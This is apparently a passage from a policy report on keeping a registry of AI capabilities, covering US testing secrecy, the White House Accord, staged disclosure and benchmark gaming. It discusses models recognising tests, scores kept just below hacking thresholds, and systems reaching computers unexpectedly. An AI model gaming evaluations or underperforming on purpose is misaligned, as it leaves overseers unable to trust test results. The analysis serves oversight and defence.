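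The argument is weaker for security. A company has to retrain staff, rewrite procedures and satisfy its lawyers before it can depend on an AI system, while a small criminal group has to do very little of this. Hacking is also easy to check, because an attacker knows at once whether the break-in worked. AI developers are another exception, because they understand the systems, own the computers and can change their own procedures within days. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that AI is already speeding up research there. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take seriously the possibility that AI will speed up AI research, but don't assume it will lead to superintelligence.

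They call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, and building it requires some knowledge of which abilities are about to spread. This knowledge is more urgent because defenders are usually large organizations, which are slow to adopt new protections. A hospital may take months to install a security update that an attacker's AI agent can study the day it comes out. An overview could measure this directly by recording, for each dangerous ability, what share of hospitals had installed the relevant updates by the day a downloadable model first had that ability.

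## Who should keep the overview, and who may read it

A list of the AI systems that can break into hospital computer networks, with their prices, would help both hospitals and attackers. Whoever keeps such a list has to decide who can read each part of it. The US government faced this decision in 2026. Its testing unit, CAISI, published some of its results early that year, but by the summer little federal testing was visible to the public.

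### How American test results became private

CAISI got early access to models through voluntary agreements. Under the first of these, Anthropic and OpenAI let NIST, CAISI's parent institute, test major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not cover every frontier developer. In May 2026 the Commerce Department signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

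CAISI still published some of its work, notably on Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported shortcomings and security risks in DeepSeek's models, and in May 2026 it released an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Publishing these reports was easy to justify because anyone who wanted to misuse DeepSeek's open-weight models could already download and study them.

On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs agencies to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are good enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that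 run critical infrastructure. The order rules out compulsory licences.

Thirty days is far more than many outside testers get. But the benchmarks cover only hacking, so the process would miss a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen.

A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes the story, links the instruction to growing concern that people could misuse models such as Claude Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI would still test models and work with other agencies. Some officials thought the order gave work that CAISI was already doing to a new group.

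Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to two White House officials on June 26 to object. One was the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, who had reportedly helped give the instruction. Budd (2026) called the NSA's expertise critical, but argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports help American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He asked the officials to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". Some of CAISI's work became public despite the pause, because AISI published results in July from the two bodies' joint test of Kimi K3.

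Officials finished the voluntary testing framework by the order's August 1 deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). They then decided to show it only to participating companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. The hacking benchmarks and the threshold for covered models are classified. The framework is not, but an official told The Next Web that this "doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

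The framework was still unreleased on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the records and received 132 pages that month, which the AI critic Gary Marcus said revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). In November the National Cyber Director's office refused to hand over key documents, despite its September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

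By then CAISI had become CAISSI. An Associated Press story of November 8, which ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), describes a unit with no permanent leader. Officials had hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the unit to report informally to one of the White House's own offices. Critics fear this will let politics influence the unit's findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and money.

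CAISSI could use the money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. The programme of 1,920 test sets a year described earlier would take about three quarters of CAISSI's budget, not including pay for the people who design the tests and read the results.

### What the White House Accord adds

The administration also asked companies to check themselves. On September 29, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments that includes independent audits and protections against models getting into computer systems unexpectedly. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

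The Accord originally had no deadlines. On December 3 the administration agreed some with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
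| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The White House said the controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That is a sensible response to the Hugging Face break-in. An auditor inside the company could also learn about models that no outside tester has seen.

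But the company chooses and pays its auditor, and audits have no completion deadline. None of the five commitments requires a company to publish the auditor's findings or give anyone a list of its models. In November, the Associated Press noted that the administration had not said how it would monitor the Accord. The most useful addition for an overview would be to have every auditor confirm that the company's list of internal models is complete and send that one finding to the government.

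### What secrecy protects

A good registry entry would also help criminals choose an AI system. From the sample entry for Ostrel 2, an attacker could learn the system's price, its hacking score and how easy it is to remove its refusals. A full overview would let the attacker compare every system on those terms.

Rival governments could learn from the overview too. Test results for unreleased models would show them how far ahead American developers are and which abilities are worth copying or stealing. If the hacking benchmarks were public, developers could train their models on the questions, or adjust a model until it scored just below the threshold. Developers also tell officials more if they trust them to keep the information private, which matters a lot when the law gives developers little reason to share anything.

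Secrecy protects less when attackers can find out the same information themselves. They can't test an unreleased model and may never discover a flaw in cryptography, so secrecy about either can give defenders valuable time. But attackers can download DeepSeek V4 Pro and test it within a day, so withholding CAISI's results on that model mostly deprives defenders who lack the skill or money to run the tests.

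Secret files aren't entirely safe either. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems creates a target for hackers. An agency can reduce this risk by storing less detail, for example by recording that a model passed a test but not the prompts that led it to pass.

### What secrecy costs

A classified benchmark can have mistakes in its answer key, as TheoPhysEval did, but far fewer people could spot them. Such mistakes could lead the NSA to put a model on the wrong side of its threshold, and no outsider could object.

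Many defenders also have no security clearance. Trump's order directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools for defence. These organizations need to know how urgent the danger is, but most can't read a classified report. Officials can pass on warnings without sharing the evidence, but that can be confusing, as the two conflicting statements about cryptography on December 2 show.

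Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londoño (2026) argues in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* that people test AI models to build trust, which a secret test can't do. If the test is secret, the public can't tell whether the government approved or blocked a model because of evidence or as a favour to a friendly company. Londoño accepts that officials should withhold details that would help someone carry out a cyberattack, but sees no reason to hide the test criteria or the definition of which models are covered.

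This argument is convincing about the rules but less so about the results. Testing also has a purpose that doesn't depend on trust, since an agency that finds a flaw and gets it fixed makes people safer even if they never hear about it.

In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 organizations argue that a framework shown only to the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage, and that Congress needs to read it before writing laws on the same subject. The signatories range from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They concede that the government may have good reasons to withhold parts of the framework.

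Secret rules are harder to defend when following them isn't really optional. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in June the government used export controls to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market until Anthropic had strengthened their security. After that, developers may find it hard to refuse a voluntary review, and small developers can't prepare for one if they aren't allowed to read the rules.

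Some AI test results would help people do harm, so the comparison that supporters of publication sometimes make with car crash tests is only partly fair. The US government crashes new cars into walls and publishes the results, but nobody can use a crash rating to injure a car's owner.

### Releasing findings in stages

These arguments concern different pieces of information, so a keeper doesn't have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. One reasonable division would be:

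| Information | Who sees it first | When everyone sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Test criteria, definitions and rules for choosing trusted partners | Everyone | Immediately |
| Overall scores for models the public can use | Everyone | Within a month of the test |
| Scores for unreleased models | Developer, government testers, selected defenders | On release, or after a fixed delay |
| A software flaw that nobody has repaired | The people who can repair it | Once most users have the repair |
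| Test questions, and ways round safeguards | Testers and the developer | When the test is retired or the safeguard fixed |

The length of the delay matters most for unreleased models. Suppose a closed model first completes a certain attack on January 1, and a downloadable model can do the same six months later, roughly the lag Epoch AI found for hacking. If the keeper tells the public after three months, defenders have three months to prepare before criminals can download a model capable of the attack. If it waits nine months, defenders learn about the attack three months after that model became available.

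A fixed delay can also become too long, because the lag before downloadable models catch up has been shrinking. It would be safer to publish as soon as a downloadable model has the ability or after three months, whichever comes first. If the keeper wants to wait longer, an outside official should have to agree, and the keeper should publish the number of overdue findings even while their contents stay secret. A rule like this would have revealed the pause at CAISI within weeks. Instead, the public learned of it from a newspaper, and Congress was still asking for an explanation in August.

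### A clearinghouse for early warnings

A secret finding about an AI system does little good unless it reaches people who can act on it. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024), published by the Federation of American Scientists, proposes that Congress create an office to receive reports of dangerous AI abilities and decide who needs to know. It divides the people involved into finders, such as developers' staff and outside testers; coordinators, who sort the reports; and defenders, who can do something about them. For each kind of risk, one agency would lead a group of officials, companies and civil society organizations that checks the reports and plans a response. The Energy Department, for example, would handle reports about nuclear weapons.

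They put the cost at $8 million a year, including 15 staff, for between 100 and 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report. That seems cheap if even one report gives hospitals a few extra months. But $8 million is four fifths of CAISSI's budget, so CAISSI would need more money to take on the work.

Trump's order creates a similarly named "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse," led by the Treasury, to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs. That is useful, but it deals with flaws in particular programs. The clearinghouse has no stated role in reporting what new AI models can do, such as finding these flaws at a tenth of the cost or helping with biology. The Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service.

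News of the weaknesses in cryptography followed much the same path that Kraprayoon and colleagues recommend. That seems to have worked, but it depended on both companies choosing to report and knowing whom to call. An independent researcher who discovers a dangerous ability in an open-weight model may not know where to report it, and might publish the finding instead.

Part of the 2024 plan is out of date. It proposed putting the office in the Commerce Department's export-control bureau because the bureau was already receiving reports under President Biden's executive order, which Trump has since revoked. In case the order was revoked, the plan suggested voluntary contracts instead, with limits on how the government could use what it learned. It also named other possible hosts, including CAISI's predecessor. If the government set up no office, an independent organization could do the job,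 though it might need protection from antitrust law to pass information between competitors.

A clearinghouse would receive reports only of abilities that somebody thought worth reporting, so it would not be an overview. But it could share staff and records with one. Staff would update a registry entry after each report and use the registry to see which other systems to check for the same ability.

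### Assessors from outside the agency

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) accepts that the hacking benchmarks will stay classified and suggests how to make them more reliable. The paper objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider with the right expertise can catch an error. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as assessors. These are non-profit laboratories, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, that work mainly for the government and already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances. Agencies would still make the final decision.

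The paper also recommends that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. Nobody outside the process currently knows why one hospital network might get early access to a strong model while another doesn't. Public criteria would reveal nothing about the models, so this recommendation would be easy to adopt.

Since the centres don't rely on developers for money, they have less reason than a company's chosen auditor to go easy on a model. They would be much less independent of the government. Many depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and a centre that often told its main customer it was wrong might worry about its next contract. The centres would probably catch technical mistakes, such as a wrong answer key or a token budget that is too small, but they would be less likely to expose a politically convenient decision. An assessor that could send its disagreements directly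 to the congressional intelligence committees would be better protected.

### Four possible keepers

| Keeper | Access | Independence | Skill | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National agency, such as CAISSI or AISI | Good if the law compels developers to report; otherwise depends on agreements | Usually independent of developers, less so of politicians | Depends on its budget; can draw on intelligence agencies | Domestic developers, and foreign models on public release |
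| International body, such as the UN's scientific panel on AI | Published evidence, unless governments agree to more | Not controlled by any one company or country | Can recruit worldwide, but mainly reviews others' tests | Nearly every country, but not military AI |
| Non-profit, such as METR or Epoch AI | Whatever is public, plus what developers allow | No minister to please, but needs donors and often developers' goodwill | High in its own field | Any public model |
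| Developers jointly, for example through the Frontier Model Forum | The best: their own internal models and usage records | Poor | Probably the highest | Members only |

A national agency is the only one of the four that could have both legal powers and access to secret intelligence. CAISSI currently has no power to compel developers, and its recent history shows that a government can quickly silence an agency that depends on it. A law could give the agency's head a fixed term and require the agency to publish regularly. Ministers could still withhold a finding, but they would have to do so in writing and tell the legislature.

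The UN's panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and summarize existing research. It has no inspectors and no right to enter a laboratory. Governments would have to grant it those powers by treaty, as they did for the IAEA. At first, an international body could be more useful by getting countries to use the same definitions and test methods, so that British and Chinese scores can be compared.

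Non-profits have done much of the best public work described so far. The government could not have ordered Epoch AI to stop publishing in June. But METR let OpenAI's staff approve what it published about GPT-5.6 Sol, because it might not have had such deep access otherwise. A non-profit that relied only on public information would not need a company's approval to publish, but it would know almost nothing about internal models.

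Developers would be better as a source of evidence for the overview than as its keepers. They know the most, but they also have the most reason to leave things out. Sharing test results with competitors could reveal their plans and lead regulators to suspect collusion. Still, each developer wants to know if a rival is being careless, and its engineers could probably spot an implausible claim faster than an official could.

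Since the strengths are so different, it makes sense to split the job. A national agency could use legally required reports to keep a restricted file on internal models and unfixed flaws. A non-profit with several years of guaranteed funding could publish everything safe to publish, without needing the agency's approval. When the agency released a delayed finding, readers could compare it with what the non-profit had said at the time. If the public overview had repeatedly been wrong about something important, the delays were probably too long.

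Splitting the job between two keepers costs more, and each might leave the full count to the other. Something similar happened with high-containment laboratories, which no federal agency took responsibility for counting. One keeper must therefore be responsible for the full count, and it should be the agency, because only the agency can see both lists.

### When developers start aiming at the score

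Whoever keeps the overview will change the behaviour they are trying to measure. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, start from the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that once people know how they are assessed, they aim for the measure instead of what it stands for. Their clearest example is Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and made the car run more cleanly until the test was over.

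AI models can do something similar without anyone telling them to, because some recognize when they are being tested. Public tests also leak into training data. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4's training data accidentally included parts of several standard benchmarks.

Most models' weights stay fixed during a test, so Gasser and colleagues go too far when they write that models adapt to a test while taking it. The adaptation mainly happens later, when the developer trains the next version, so a keeper has some time to change the questions.

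Developers want high scores on tests that customers read, but may want low scores on tests where a high score brings legal duties. A model could therefore look better at coding and worse at hacking than it really is, although the two abilities overlap a lot. If a model's coding scores rise sharply while its hacking scores stay just below a threshold, a tester should look more closely at the hacking result.

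Classified benchmarks help with part of this problem, since developers can't train on questions they have never seen. But the order allows officials to share assessments with developers, who could work out roughly where the threshold lies from a series of results. Secrecy also means fewer people can notice when a test has stopped working.

Gasser and colleagues recommend using several evaluators with different incentives, publishing several measures instead of one combined score, and retiring every benchmark on a set date unless someone shows that it still works. All three would suit an overview with two keepers. Gasser and colleagues also think a failing test is worth studying, because it shows how developers respond to being measured. They suggest watching for signs such as scores that suddenly reach the maximum, top models that become hard to tell apart, and gains on a test that don't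 appear in real use.

A keeper can check for this by holding back some questions. For example, a test might have 200 published questions and 50 secret ones of equal difficulty. The best model might score 60% on both sets at first, then a year later score 85% on the published questions but only 68% on the secret ones. About two thirds of the apparent progress (17 of 25 points) would then be specific to the published questions. With only 50 secret questions the estimate would be rough, but a gap that large is enough reason to retire the published ones.
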